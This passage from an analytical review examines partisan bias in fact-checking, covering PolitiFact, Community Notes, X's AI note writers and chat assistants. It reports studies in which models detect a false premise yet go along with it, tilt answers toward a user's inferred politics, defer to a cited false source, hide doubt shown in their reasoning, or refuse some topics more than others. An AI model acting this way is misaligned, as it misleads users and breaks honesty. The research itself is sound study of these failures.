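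The remaining difference could be bias or error in the scores, which matched the majority view of trained students on 80% of a sample of 200 posts. A control could also hide bias, as in the Austrian newspaper study. One control measures how often the politicians and organizations an author follows have made statements that PolitiFact, itself accused of bias, rated false. Users had also selected these posts by requesting notes on them. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) reports that requests disproportionately target Democrats, and calls it "an open question" whether the partisan gaps reflect biased selection or real differences in misinformation.

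SynoSys' *Do Community Notes have a party preference?* (2025) found a different pattern in almost 9,000 German-language notes, each with at least 20 ratings. The Greens attracted more notes than any other party, but raters found few of those notes helpful. If the Greens didn't post more than other parties, the large number of notes and the low share rated helpful both suggest that people applied a lower bar when writing notes about them. The published notes showed no clear political trend, which suggests that the rating stage removed much of the imbalance.

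### A checker who can check only one politician

In theory, the hit-rate test can still work if people change their behavior in response to scrutiny. In Knowles and colleagues' model of police searches, drivers respond to frequent searches of their group by carrying less contraband, until the group's hit rate equals the officers' threshold for searching. Simoiu and colleagues cite the criticism that this model requires every driver to know exactly how likely a search is.

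In *Why Us and not Them?*, Andreottola and Louis-Sidois (2025) apply similar reasoning to fact-checkers. Their model has two rival politicians, a fact-checker and voters. On each issue, either both politicians have a true fact on their side or only one does. A politician without a true fact can admit it or invent one. If both report a fact, the fact-checker picks one politician to check, and everyone learns whether that politician's fact is true. The voters then choose between the politicians.

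Voters want a politician with a true fact, though random swings in popularity also affect their choice. A politician gains 1 from winning. One who is caught inventing a fact loses the election and also suffers a "shame cost." An impartial checker gains 1 for exposing a false fact, whichever politician reported it, and nothing for confirming a true one.

Suppose that out of 100 issues, both politicians have a true fact on 40, only the Democrat has one on 40, and only the Republican has one on 20. The shame cost is 0.1. If the checker always checked the Republican, the Republican would stop inventing facts, and the Democrat would invent one whenever it was useful. The checker would then do better by switching to the Democrat. Always checking the Democrat would create the same problem in reverse, so the checker has to divide the checks between them.

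A checker whose sole aim is to catch falsehoods will divide the checks between the two politicians only if both are equally likely to be reporting a false fact. The Democrat lacks a true fact on 20 issues and invents one every time. The Republican lacks one on 40 issues, so to keep the likelihoods equal, the Republican must invent a fact on 20 of them and admit to having none on the other 20. That leaves 80 issues on which both report a fact, and each politician's fact is false on 20 of them, or 25%.

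The risk of a check keeps the Republican from inventing facts more often. In equilibrium, the checker picks the Republican 77% of the time, so inventing a fact carries an expected penalty from shame of 0.077 (0.77 × 0.1). The other 23% of the time, the checker confirms the Democrat's fact, and voters think the Republican's is true with probability 40 ÷ 60, which gives the Republican a one-in-three chance of winning. The expected gain is also 0.077 (0.23 × 0.33), so the Republican does equally well by inventing a fact or admitting to having none.

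An impartial checker can therefore check one side far more often, but should find the same share of falsehoods on both sides. In the example, this holds even though the Republican lacks a true fact twice as often. If the shame cost is above one-third, the checker could also check the two politicians equally often.

PolitiFact's record from January 2009 to January 2013 doesn't match that prediction. Andreottola and Louis-Sidois count about 2,200 checks of Republicans, 69% of them rated false, and about 1,200 checks of Democrats, 56% of them rated false. They used an OpenAI model to assign speakers to parties, and they count "Half True" as false. They conclude that PolitiFact was not an impartial seeker of falsehoods, but that two opposite biases could explain the record.

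One possibility is a mild bias against Democrats. Suppose the checker gains 1.5 for exposing a Democrat's false fact and 1 for exposing a Republican's. It will divide its checks between them only if the Republican's facts are false 1.5 times as often. At a lower ratio, it would gain more by checking only the Democrat. So the Republican, whom the checker is less eager to catch, ends up with the worse record. Andreottola and Louis-Sidois suggest that the motive for such a bias could be innocent, because PolitiFact's readers lean left and probably hear more Democratic claims, so correcting those claims helps them more.

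The other is a strong bias in favor of Democrats. The checker gains 1 for exposing a Republican's false claim and, say, 0.4 for confirming a Democrat's true one, but nothing for exposing a Democrat's false one. This is close to what PolitiFact's critics allege. The table below shows the model's results for all three kinds of checker, with the same 100 issues and shame cost.

| | Share of checks on Republicans | Republican facts false | Democratic facts false |
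|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial checker | 77% | 25% | 25% |
| Mild bias against Democrats | 74% | 33% | 22% |
| Strong bias for Democrats | 75% | 31% | 23% |
| PolitiFact, 2009–2013 | 65% | 69% | 56% |

The two biased checkers produce almost the same record, so nobody could tell them apart from published ratings. Either bias can explain PolitiFact's record only if Republicans lack a true fact more often than Democrats. The paper says the strong bias doesn't require this difference, but the conditions it derives do. Within the model, then, PolitiFact's record implies both a biased checker and a real difference between the parties.

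The argument that PolitiFact isn't impartial depends on the model's assumption about what impartial checkers want. A checker who picks the most famous speakers, as Greene and colleagues found PolitiFact largely did in Congress, isn't trying to catch as many falsehoods as possible. Such a checker has no reason to shift attention until the two shares are equal, and could find 69% and 56% without favoring anyone.

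### When the assistant can check everything

The model predicts equal shares because its checker has only one check for two politicians, so each check of one is a missed chance to catch the other. An AI assistant that can check both doesn't face that choice. If the politicians in the example invented a fact whenever they lacked one, an assistant that checked every claim would find 40 false facts from the Republican and 20 from the Democrat, even though it treated them impartially.

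The prediction also requires politicians to know how often they are checked and to care about getting caught. That is plausible for a senator whom PolitiFact rates in public, but much less so for a politician checked by a chat assistant, whose corrections are usually private. If a user's request for a newsletter item contains a politician's false claim, the politician will probably never learn whether the assistant corrected it, and so has no reason to become more careful.

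Finally, the checker in the model chooses which politician to check, but not which of that politician's claims. Andreottola and Louis-Sidois rule out a checker who picks one side's doubtful statements and the other side's sound ones, or who hides some results. Their reason is that professional guidelines forbid these practices. Ostermeier suspected PolitiFact of selecting statements in the first way. An assistant that checked everything could still mention the errors it found in one party's claims and leave out those in the other's.

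## What AI fact-checkers on social platforms pick out

AI assistants on X check only some posts. If they correct one party's posts more often than another's, the imbalance can come from the users who question posts, the platform that passes some of those posts to AI note writers, or the model that picks which ones to correct. A developer can reasonably blame users for an imbalance in what they question, but not for one that its own filters create.

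### Whose posts users question

*@Grok Is This True?* provides the best evidence on who asks AI bots for fact-checks. The February 2026 version reported 1,671,841 fact-checking requests to Grok and Perplexity, or 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots. A September 2026 version, which Wack and Warren cite under the new title *Fact-checking using AI*, lowers the count to 1,555,275.

People who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while those who asked Perplexity were more likely to be Democrats. Co-author Rand put the gaps at 59% for Grok and 16% for Perplexity in a Bluesky summary of the paper's February version. Users from both parties were more likely to question posts by Republicans, who were about twice as likely as Democrats to be the target of a request. Both bots also rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts inaccurate more often.

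Partisans attacking the other side can't fully explain why Republican posts were questioned more, because Republicans questioned them too. Another possible explanation is that people only question posts they see. If 70% of the political posts in a Republican's feed come from other Republicans, and that person questions all posts at the same rate, 70% of the questions will be about Republican posts. For Democrats, this explanation works only if X shows them more Republican posts than Democratic ones. Testing it requires a record of what each group saw, not just a count of requests. Republican posts also received more checks and had a larger share rated false, the same inconclusive combination as in the Community Notes data.

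Grok's verdicts compare better with human fact-checkers' ratings in the September version than in the February version. In the February version, which used 100 posts, Grok agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time. According to Wack and Warren, the September version used 188 posts and three professional fact-checkers. Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. The gap between Grok and the fact-checkers shrank from 9.5 points to 1.4, partly because the fact-checkers agreed with one another less. Because they disagree this often, an auditor's list of false posts could change a lot depending on who compiles it.

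The choice of bot also matters. The two bots agreed on 52.6% of the posts they both rated, and on 13.6% one called the post true and the other false. In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, the bots' fact-checks shifted beliefs, but when participants knew which model had written each fact-check, their responses to Grok's split along party lines.

### Requests for Community Notes

Users can also request a Community Note, but far more ask for one than get one. Chuai and colleagues counted 5,888,351 requests for 2,427,451 posts between July 2024 and May 2025. X alerted its most successful note writers only after a post had received five requests, and only 6.3% of the posts reached that number. Any contributor could still find the others without an alert.

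Even above that threshold, writers' priorities differed from requesters'. Among requested posts, writers were more likely to choose those that were about entertainment or finance or that made definite claims, and less likely to choose political ones. Chuai and colleagues estimate that requests prompted notes on only about 12% of the posts. When requests had an effect, they shifted writers' attention toward politics.

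Requesters also favor popular posts more than note writers do. Pilarski and Pröllochs (2026), in *Supply vs. Demand in Community-Based Fact-Checking on Social Media*, compared 558,190 requests with the same number of notes. The requested posts averaged 4.8 million views, and the posts with notes averaged 2.2 million. These averages describe where the demand goes, but they exaggerate the difference between typical posts, because a post is counted once for every sampled request and popular posts attract many.

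Users on X disproportionately ask Grok about Republicans' posts, but *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* found that they disproportionately request notes on Democrats' posts. So even on a single platform, knowing that users chose the posts doesn't tell an auditor which party's posts to expect more corrections of.

Grok and Community Notes may also compete. Indicator, a news site, describes a study by Zhou and Hou that projected Community Notes activity from the three months before Grok's launch. In the three months after the launch, requests, notes, ratings and the number of contributors all fell significantly below the projection. If people who would have requested a note ask Grok instead, the posts that reach note writers will change even if the note system stays the same.

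### What X passes to AI note writers

AI writers, unlike human contributors, can choose posts only from feeds that X assembles. During Li and Bakker's trial, from November 2025 to January 2026, those feeds held only posts that enough users had flagged, but X has since loosened that rule. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), by X's own Community Notes team, describes four feeds that were running in June 2026.

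| Feed | What puts a post in it | Posts per day | Share of all post views on X | Share of posts with displayed human notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Several note requests (strongest demand) | 428 | 0.9% | 24.3% |
| Large | Several note requests | 2,308 | 2.4% | 52.5% |
| XL | One note request | 6,489 | 5.0% | 70.3% |
| XXL | One indirect sign of doubt | 24,389 | 8.1% | 73.4% |

A reply asking Grok whether a post is true could be an indirect sign of doubt. The last column gives the share of posts that appeared in each feed, out of all those with a human-written note that X later displayed. About a quarter of these posts did not appear in even the largest feed, so an AI writer had no chance to correct them.

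The feeds could easily differ in their party mix, though this is a guess because Miller and colleagues don't report the mix for any feed. If note requests lean toward Democrats' posts and questions to Grok lean toward Republicans', the Small feed should contain a larger share of Democrats' posts than the XXL feed. X's own AI writer uses all four feeds, while other AI writers take 64% of their notes from the Small feed and 31% from the Large one. Two writers with identical models could end up with different partisan records because they use different feeds.

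AI writers can submit only notes that call a post misleading, while humans used the "not misleading" option for 17.6% of their notes in Purnell's data. When an AI writer checks a senator's post and finds it accurate, the check leaves no public record, so auditors can't run a hit-rate test on AI writers' public notes.

### What the AI writers' notes were about

The AI notes in Purnell's data made up 7.4% of all Community Notes over the seven months. Their number grew from 93 in September 2025 to 8,109 in February 2026. Note writers tick one or more boxes to say what is wrong with a post, and AI writers ticked the boxes below more often than human writers did.

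| Problem with the post | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Missing important context | 80.3% | 59.5% |
| Factual error | 67.9% | 58.1% |
| Unverified claim presented as fact | 44.1% | 34.3% |
| Manipulated media | 39.4% | 13.3% |

Part of the difference arises because AI writers ticked an average of 2.3 of these four boxes per note, compared with 1.7 for humans. Ticking more boxes would raise the human figure for manipulated media only from 13.3% to about 19%, which is still well below the AI writers' 39.4%. AI writers may seek out altered images and videos, or they may apply the label to posts that humans would describe differently. Comparing AI and human labels on the same posts would show which.

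Humans also wrote many notes about cryptocurrency spam, a topic AI writers mostly ignored. Raters approved 15.8% of AI notes on politics, 22.2% on celebrities and entertainment, and 25.9% on satire and jokes. Wack and Warren also found that political notes in general were seldom displayed. Among the posts that users asked Grok about, 20.2% of those on politics had a note but only 2.7% had a displayed one, compared with 15.2% and 5.1% of those on technology.

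These approval rates affect selection because X uses them to set each AI writer's daily limit. X subtracts the notes that raters rejected from those they approved and divides by the total. A writer that scores 10% can submit 50 notes a day, and one that scores 20% can submit 500. If we ignore rejected notes, a writer that covered only politics, with 15.8% approved, could submit about 250 notes a day and get 39 displayed. One that covered only celebrities, with 22.2% approved, could submit 500 and get 111 displayed. Developers who want to correct as many posts as possible therefore have a strong reason to avoid politics, and the same reason to avoid any party whose supporters vote down notes on its politicians.

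### Models that predict what is worth checking

A check-worthiness model scores each sentence or post, and fact-checkers or other software then start with the highest-scoring ones. Developers usually train the model on examples that people have labeled, so its scores reflect what those people thought was important. If the labelers found one party's exaggerations more alarming, the model will tend to rank similar exaggerations higher.

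X's writer uses a variant called the Notable Post Model. It predicts whether a post will receive a note that raters approve, not whether the post is false. Its inputs include the post's text and engagement, and the author's follower count, verification status, and history in Community Notes. Using that history could make selection self-reinforcing. Suppose two politicians post equally many falsehoods, but contributors happened to correct the first one more often last year. The model may then rank the first politician's new posts higher, which would lead to more notes and a longer history.

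On the XXL feed, the model discards 83% of posts, including some it should keep. The feed contains 73.4% of the posts with displayed human notes before this filter and 55.8% after it, so the model loses about a quarter of them. The overall loss rate can hide a partisan difference. If the posts were split evenly between two parties, a model that kept 76% of each party's posts would have the same overall loss rate as one that kept 86% of party A's and 66% of party B's. Miller and colleagues report the model's performance by feed but not by party.

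There is some evidence that check-worthiness models can benefit groups unequally. Neumann and Wolczynski (2023), in *Does AI-Assisted Fact-Checking Disproportionately Benefit Majority Groups Online?*, simulated the spread of true and false information through a large Twitter network and tested several ways of training such a model. Even when the training data represented communities equally or in proportion to their size, the benefits could still go mainly to majority communities. The inequality shrank when fact-checkers considered diversity in using the model's recommendations. Because this was a simulation of online communities, it doesn't show which party's false claims a real model misses.

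### From a draft to a displayed note

Li and Bakker's AI writer produced only 1,614 notes, on 1,597 posts. Of those posts, 783 (49%) had no human note, which suggests that the AI writer reached posts that humans had passed over. The posts it annotated also included more videos and conspiracy theories than posts with only human notes did. On the 814 posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first, because the AI writer had to wait for users to flag posts.

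X's own system, the Community Writer, is much larger. It wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of displayed ones in June 2026, so Purnell's 7.4% now greatly understates AI's role. When another writer also proposed a note on a post, the Community Writer proposed its note first 60% of the time.

The table follows posts through its pipeline over 28 days. A post can appear in more than one column as requests accumulate.

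| Number of posts | Small | Large | XL | XXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the feed | 11,995 | 64,627 | 181,702 | 682,889 |
| Kept by the Notable Post Model | 11,995 (not used) | 55,840 | 98,858 | 116,649 |
| With a draft note | 6,938 | 41,922 | 69,857 | 76,787 |
| With a submitted note | 1,969 | 12,496 | 14,124 | 8,981 |
| With a displayed note | 206 | 988 | 1,361 | 946 |

Two versions of Grok research each post, and either can decline to write a draft if it finds that the post needs no context or that the sources are too weak. Drafts therefore exist only for posts that at least one version judged it could usefully correct. The system submitted nothing on 88% of posts in the XXL feed.

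Several filters, which Miller and colleagues call rejectors, discard drafts. One predicts whether raters will approve the note. Another checks for repeated mistakes by comparing the draft with 100 recent notes that raters approved and 100 that they rejected or that the system deleted. A third checks screenshots of the post and the cited sources to catch notes that describe an image as out of context without showing the original. Some of the discarded drafts were surely wrong or unnecessary, but an accurate correction can also be discarded because raters are unlikely to agree on it.

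A filter like this can widen a partisan gap that raters create. Suppose parties A and B each have 1,000 false posts, and the system drafts a correct note on every one. The notes on A's posts have between a 0% and 20% chance of approval, spread evenly. B's supporters vote down more notes, so the range for B's posts is 0% to 16%. If the system submitted every note, X would display about 100 on A's posts and 80 on B's. If it submits only notes with at least a 10% chance, it submits 500 for A and 375 for B, and X displays about 75 and 49. The ratio of A's displayed notes to B's rises from 1.25 to 1.54, even though the filter doesn't use party as an input.

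The system can also withdraw a note after submitting it. Once a note has three ratings, a separate model checks every 60 seconds whether it has a reasonable chance of approval. The model counts helpful and unhelpful ratings, and the reasons given for them, separately for raters at each end of the usual spectrum of opinion and for those in the middle. The system deletes a note with three or four ratings only if the model's confidence is very high, and it applies a lower threshold from five ratings on. A note generally needs about 10 ratings before X can display it, so a few early ratings can lead the system to withdraw a note before it is eligible for display.

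Miller and colleagues built this step to save volunteers' time, and it seems to work. The Community Writer produces more than half of displayed notes while using 22% of ratings. Sorting ratings by viewpoint should also help the model discount an early rush of votes from one side. But deletion complicates audits because a withdrawn note often disappears before raters can formally reject it. A score like Purnell's verdict success rate, which counts only approved and rejected notes, would therefore overstate the success of a writer that deletes its failures. An auditor who counts only surviving notes would also miss any tendency to withdraw corrections of one party sooner than those of another.

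It is hard to say how many AI notes correct posts that would otherwise have gone uncorrected. Of posts with a displayed note, 42% had no human note and 30% had no AI note. Miller and colleagues interpret the 42% as added coverage, but some of those AI notes may have replaced human ones, since a volunteer who sees a good AI note has no reason to write another. Replacement can't account for all of them, though, because the total number of displayed notes per day rose by 86% in the year after AI writers arrived.

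### How close these studies come to a flag rate

None of these studies measures the share of claims flagged in a full pool, and most start with posts that somebody had already picked out. The closest thing to an independent pool comes from NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites and collected false posts about the 2026 midterm elections. Of those posts, 93.1% had no Community Note, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026).

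| Source | Pool | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wack and Warren | Posts that users asked Grok about and Grok judged false | 25.4% had a note calling them misleading; 7.0% had a displayed one |
| Chuai and colleagues | Posts with at least five note requests, true or false | 53.6% had a note |
| Miller and colleagues | Posts with displayed human notes | 73.4% reached the largest AI feed |
| The Straits Times | False election posts that NewsGuard collected | 6.9% had a displayed note |

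The two estimates of the share of false posts that displayed a note are almost the same, at 7.0% and 6.9%, though different people chose the posts in different ways. It is therefore fairly safe to say that X leaves the great majority of prominent false posts without a note. The estimates don't show whether false posts from one party get notes more often than those from the other. NewsGuard found notes on 13 posts, which implies a pool of about 190. If that pool were split evenly between two parties, the margin of error on the difference between their rates would be about 7 percentage points, as large as the overall rate.

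Wack and Warren's pool of posts is more promising. Grok judged roughly 9,250 of them false, and the researchers have released every post's identifier. If someone could determine the posters' politics for 2,000 of these false posts on each side, the margin of error would fall to about 1.6 points. The result would still cover only posts that someone doubted, and it would depend on Grok's verdicts. When Wack and Warren had Perplexity judge a sample, it agreed with 79.8% of Grok's "false" verdicts.

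Measuring the true flag rate requires a sample of posts drawn at random or in proportion to views, rather than picked because they looked doubtful. People who don't know who wrote a post or whether it has a note would then judge whether it is false. This would take a lot of checking because most posts are not false. If one sampled post in 20 were false, finding 2,000 false posts for each of the two parties would take 80,000 checks.

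To find the cause of a gap, an auditor would also need to know at which stage the system dropped each false post. Much of that record already exists. The Community Writer logs its inputs each time a post appears in a feed, and X has published the system's code and prompts. The most useful missing record is the list of discarded drafts, which covers about 67,800 posts in four weeks for the XXL feed alone. Fact-checkers could sample these drafts by party and check how many were accurate. Outsiders can also watch the feeds by running their own AI writer, but X opens the XXL feed only to writers whose approved notes outnumber their rejected ones by at least 100 over the previous 90 days.

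## When chat assistants leave a false claim uncorrected

On X, users and feeds determine much of what an assistant checks. In a private chat, the false claim is part of the user's request, and whether it gets corrected depends on the model alone. The model has to recognize the error and then interrupt the task to point it out. A model that recognizes 95% of false claims but points out only half of those corrects 47.5% of all false claims.

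Whether a model corrects a false claim depends on how the user words the task, whether the user states the claim or assumes it, and what the claim is about. It may also depend on who made the claim and who is asking.

### The same error, alone and inside a task

Chen and colleagues found correction suppression in all eight models they tested. In one example, the user asks for the key features of Tesla's Model S "when it first launched in 2008." The car reached customers in 2012, and DeepSeek-V3.2 corrected the date when it received the question alone. When the user added that this was for a literature review, asked for formal academic prose, and told the model to stick to exactly what the request outlined, DeepSeek-V3.2 described the car's 2008 debut.

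When false premises were placed inside a task, models accepted between 19.3% (Qwen3.5-Plus) and 89.6% (GPT-5.1) of those they had corrected when shown them alone. These are worst-case figures because the researchers tried up to ten task wordings for each premise and counted the correction as suppressed if the model fully accepted the premise under any of them. GPT-5.1's 10.0% correction rate inside tasks therefore means it resisted every wording for only 10.0% of the premises. Suppression rates were much lower in a separate test that combined all the parts of a task into one prompt per premise.

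| Model | Accepted under at least one of up to ten wordings (of premises corrected alone) | Accepted under one combined wording (of all 300 premises) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 89.6% | 30.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 84.0% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.9% | 58.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 81.2% | 50.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.0% | 4.0% |

Repeated tries can explain a gap this large. If a model has a 4% chance of accepting a premise on each try, it will accept about a third of premises at least once in ten tries (1 − 0.96¹⁰ = 34%). The right-hand column better reflects what happens when someone makes a single request.

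Chen and colleagues also added parts of the task one at a time. Describing the user's role and purpose raised the acceptance rate by an average of only 0.4 percentage points across six models. A length limit raised it by 8.9 points, and a mild instruction against extra content raised it by 10.1.

Stronger instructions had much larger effects. With a 50-word limit and no instruction about extra content, GPT-5.1 accepted 10.3% of the premises. It accepted 61.0% when told there was no need to verify the basics, and 90.0% when asked for plain facts without caveats. The failures under the word limit alone are harder to excuse, because a user who asks only for 50 words has not asked the model to leave errors uncorrected. Under the most aggressive prompt, which told the model to ignore its safety guidelines and not question the premise, it accepted only 38.0%. Chen and colleagues suggest that this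 prompt triggered the model's trained refusals, which they count as corrections.

Gemini 3 Flash accepted 14.7% of the premises with no length limit, 29.3% with a limit of 50 words, and 39.5% with a limit of 3,000 words. Because the rate was higher with the looser limit, lack of room doesn't explain why length limits matter.

### Does the model still register the error?

Chen and colleagues examined the inner workings of Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on 134 false premises that it corrected when they were stated alone but accepted when they were part of a task. Each layer of a language model represents every piece of text as a long list of numbers. For the words of the false claim, these lists were almost identical whether the claim came alone or in a task. The model's estimates of how improbable those words were also matched closely (a correlation of 0.96).

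The model did, however, give the false claim about 40% less attention in the early layers when the claim was part of a task. By the middle layers, the model's internal states had separated clearly into those that led to a correction and those that led to compliance. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model detects the error but that the task makes it less likely to point the error out.

The matching numbers are weaker evidence for this than they seem. This kind of model processes text in order, so instructions that come after a claim can't change how the model represented the claim. In the Tesla example, the instructions about style and extra content all came after the claim. Surprise also doesn't show that the model recognized a falsehood, since an unusual true statement can be just as surprising.

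A further experiment provides stronger evidence. The researchers used 30 other premises to calculate the average difference between the model's internal state when it corrected a claim and when it complied. They then added that difference to the model's internal state while it answered. The model corrected or at least questioned 58.2% of the 134 premises, without being given any new facts. When it was simply instructed to check the user's facts, it corrected or questioned 20.5%. However, adding the difference also lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning from 77.6% to 61.0%.

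Chen and colleagues tested commercial models between January and March 2026. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on the models released since, but Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, tested a related weakness in GPT-5.4, Grok-4.20, Gemini-3.1-Pro and five open models. They asked trivia questions and added a note attributing a particular wrong answer to a "verified source". The note led seven of the eight models to answer incorrectly on 45% to 88% of the questions they otherwise got right. Gemini-3.1-Pro showed no increase in wrong answers.

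In most of the models, the note had a larger effect than a user who claimed to be an expert and gave the same wrong answer. An assistant may therefore be less likely to correct an error in a pasted article or a search result than the same error in the user's own words.

### Claims that the user takes for granted

A user can state a false claim outright or build it into a question. Asking how old the king of France is *presupposes* that France has a king, because the question makes sense only if there is one. Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025) use this example in *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* to show how a falsehood can enter a conversation. If the answer is "65," both sides seem to agree that France has a king, though neither has said so.

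In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, Davide and Collovà (2026) tested Minerva-7B, a small Italian model, on 25 falsehoods using two kinds of prompt. The model accepted 18 of them when the prompt presupposed the falsehood and asked about something else, but only one to four, depending on the phrasing, when the prompt stated the falsehood and then asked for the truth. The prompts differed both in what they asked about and in whether they presupposed or stated the claim, so the comparison can't show how much each difference contributes. In ordinary conversation, though, these differences usually occur together.

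Lachenmaier and colleagues tested political presuppositions. They built 882 loaded questions about four parties from 38 policy statements on the Wahl-O-Mat, an official German website where parties record whether they agree with each statement so that voters can compare them. One question asked whether voters resented the fact that the AfD, a far-right party, opposed permanent border controls within the EU, though the party supports them.

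GPT-4o rejected the false presupposition in 38.1% of its answers, accepted it in 41.4%, and was unclear in the rest. Two smaller models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, rejected it in 20.7% and 10.4% of their answers, respectively.

Lack of knowledge explains only part of this. The researchers also asked GPT-4o directly about each party's positions, six times per position. Even when all six answers were right, GPT-4o rejected the false presupposition in all three attempts for only 52.7% of the loaded questions. It also tended to agree. It answered 89.5% of direct questions correctly when the right answer was yes, but 63.6% when it was no.

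Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, do somewhat better. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, used about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge. They turned each claim into five requests:

- a neutral question
- a question hinting that the user believes the claim
- a question assuming that evidence for it exists
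- a request for an article supporting it
- a demand for such an article with citations or other authoritative support

Reasoning improved overall accuracy by 2 to 11 percentage points, but the reasoning models still failed to challenge 26% to 42% of false claims. For the demand with citations, the failure rate was 37% to 70%. The last two requests are also writing tasks, so part of the increase may come from the effect that Chen and colleagues found rather than from a stronger presupposition.

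The researchers then read 240 answers in which two of the models had supported false claims. In 57% of them, the model's written reasoning expressed uncertainty, but the final answers generally sounded confident, so users would not have known about the doubt.

### Topics that trigger refusals

Models refuse to write in support of claims on some topics. Bakke and Heggelund (2025), in *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, came across this while studying a fact-checking system that has a language model write imaginary fact-checking passages about a claim, then searches for real documents that resemble them. They asked Llama 3.1 8B for passages supporting each of 500 claims, and separately for passages refuting them.

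The model refused at least one request for a supporting passage on 94 claims (18.8%), but refused at least one request for a refuting passage on only two (0.4%). It would not argue that 5G causes COVID-19 or that leaked documents showed the Trump administration accusing the singer Billie Eilish of destroying the country.

A fact-checker that declines to argue for falsehoods is not biased. The standard version of the system judged two-thirds of the 500 claims false. The refusals would be a problem if they depended on a claim's topic rather than its truth. Comparing refusal rates for true and false claims about the same subject would show whether they did. Bakke and Heggelund did not break the refusals down by political side.

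In their system, the refusals had little effect on the outcome. About half of the documents the system found differed between the supporting and refuting versions, but the share of claims in each verdict category differed from the standard version by at most four percentage points. A chat assistant usually has no later stage to make up for a refusal, because the refusal is the answer the user gets. The user learns that something is wrong with the request, but may not learn what is false.

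Refusal rates in newer models also vary widely by topic. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) tested models on political questions with invented user biographies attached. Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 72% of the questions about abortion, 4.5% of those about Gaza and 2.5% of those about Ukraine. If an assistant's corrections varied this much by topic, they could easily favor one party.

### Who made the claim

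In *From Leniency to Suspicion*, AlDahoul and Zaki (2026) tested whether a poster's job affects an AI fact-checker's verdict. They attached claims that PolitiFact had rated to invented social media accounts. In the most tightly controlled version of the test, each claim appeared under four accounts that differed only in the poster's job, such as line cook or accountant.

The researchers compared models before and after *post-training*, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant. Of six model families, only the two that used Tülu-3, an openly published training recipe, doubted lower-status posters more after post-training. The effect was less than one percentage point. Meta's own assistant, trained from the same base model as one of the two, did not show the effect, which suggests that the recipe caused it.

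OLMo-2 32B, one of the two affected models, was slightly more inclined to believe lower-status posters before post-training and slightly less inclined afterward. The poster's job changed the final verdict in about 2% of comparisons, and after post-training these changes favored neither higher- nor lower-status posters.

On October 10, 2026, AlDahoul and Zaki sent 800 claims to seven commercial models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. None of the models rated a claim more likely to be false when the poster had lower status. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated such claims slightly less likely to be false, by 0.62 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Information about the poster did affect the ratings, since all seven models gave a claim a higher chance of being false if the poster had two earlier posts rated false.

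A smaller test added the labels "Proud Democrat" and "Proud Republican" to accounts that posted politically neutral claims. Post-training shifted two models toward doubting Republicans more than Democrats and shifted OLMo-2 32B the opposite way. The largest shift was roughly 2.5 percentage points. Neutral claims help isolate the label's effect, but they can't show how a model treats a falsehood that helps the speaker's party. Grok rates more real posts by Republicans than by Democrats inaccurate, but those posts differ in content as well as author, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of party.

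Party labels also affect how language models judge a statement's tone. In *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024) used language models to repeat an experiment in which human coders had labeled political statements as positive, negative or neutral. The human coders were biased only when a statement came from an extreme party, while the models were biased by party names even for center-left and center-right parties. The experiment did not test judgments of whether a statement is true.

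AlDahoul and Zaki cite *Unequal Verdicts* (2026), in which Chalehchaleh, Farahbakhsh and Crespi found that changing the speaker's gender changed models' true-or-false verdicts on political statements. AlDahoul and Zaki also cite a 2025 study by Germani and Spitale as evidence that a speaker's nationality can change how much models agree with the same text.

All of these experiments ask the model for a judgment, so they can't show whether it would have volunteered one.

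### Who is asking

The user's politics may also matter. *Framing the Narrative* reports that models declined the same question more often when the user's biography suggested they were conservative. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) found that six models moved their political answers to the right for a user who claimed to be a conservative Republican. The smallest of these shifts was more than three times the largest shift to the left for a user who claimed to be the left-wing counterpart.

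According to the paper, this is because the models' usual answers already lean left, which leaves little room to move further left. Models that leaned further left to begin with did move further right for the Republican.

The two findings suggest different risks for a conservative user. An assistant that refuses more often would give fewer answers, while one that agrees more often could correct fewer falsehoods that appeal to conservatives. Neither study tested false claims, so it is unclear whether either pattern extends to corrections.

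### Do corrections differ by political side?

No published study appears to have compared how often chat assistants correct falsehoods that please the left with how often they correct those that please the right during ordinary tasks. There is good evidence that correction is uneven, but not that it favors either political side.

The closest evidence is a breakdown by party of GPT-4o's answers to the German loaded questions. Its last column covers only positions on which GPT-4o had answered all six direct questions correctly.

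| Party the false claim was about | Answers that rejected the claim | Questions on which all three answers rejected it, when GPT-4o knew the position |
|---|---|---|
| AfD (far right) | 60.5% | 56.9% |
| Die Linke (left) | 39.9% | 51.9% |
| CDU/CSU (center right) | 26.1% | 46.3% |
| SPD (center left) | 26.0% | 50.0% |

The two center parties have almost the same rejection rate, so the main divide is between the center and the extremes, not between left and right. The columns use different measures, but the gap between the AfD and the other parties is much smaller in the last column. This suggests that GPT-4o rejected more false claims about the AfD largely because it knew that party's positions better. Knowledge may not fully explain the difference, since GPT-4o also rejected claims about the AfD more often when its knowledge was weak. Lachenmaier and colleagues leave open whether GPT-4o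 is biased against the party or imitates how people challenge controversial topics.

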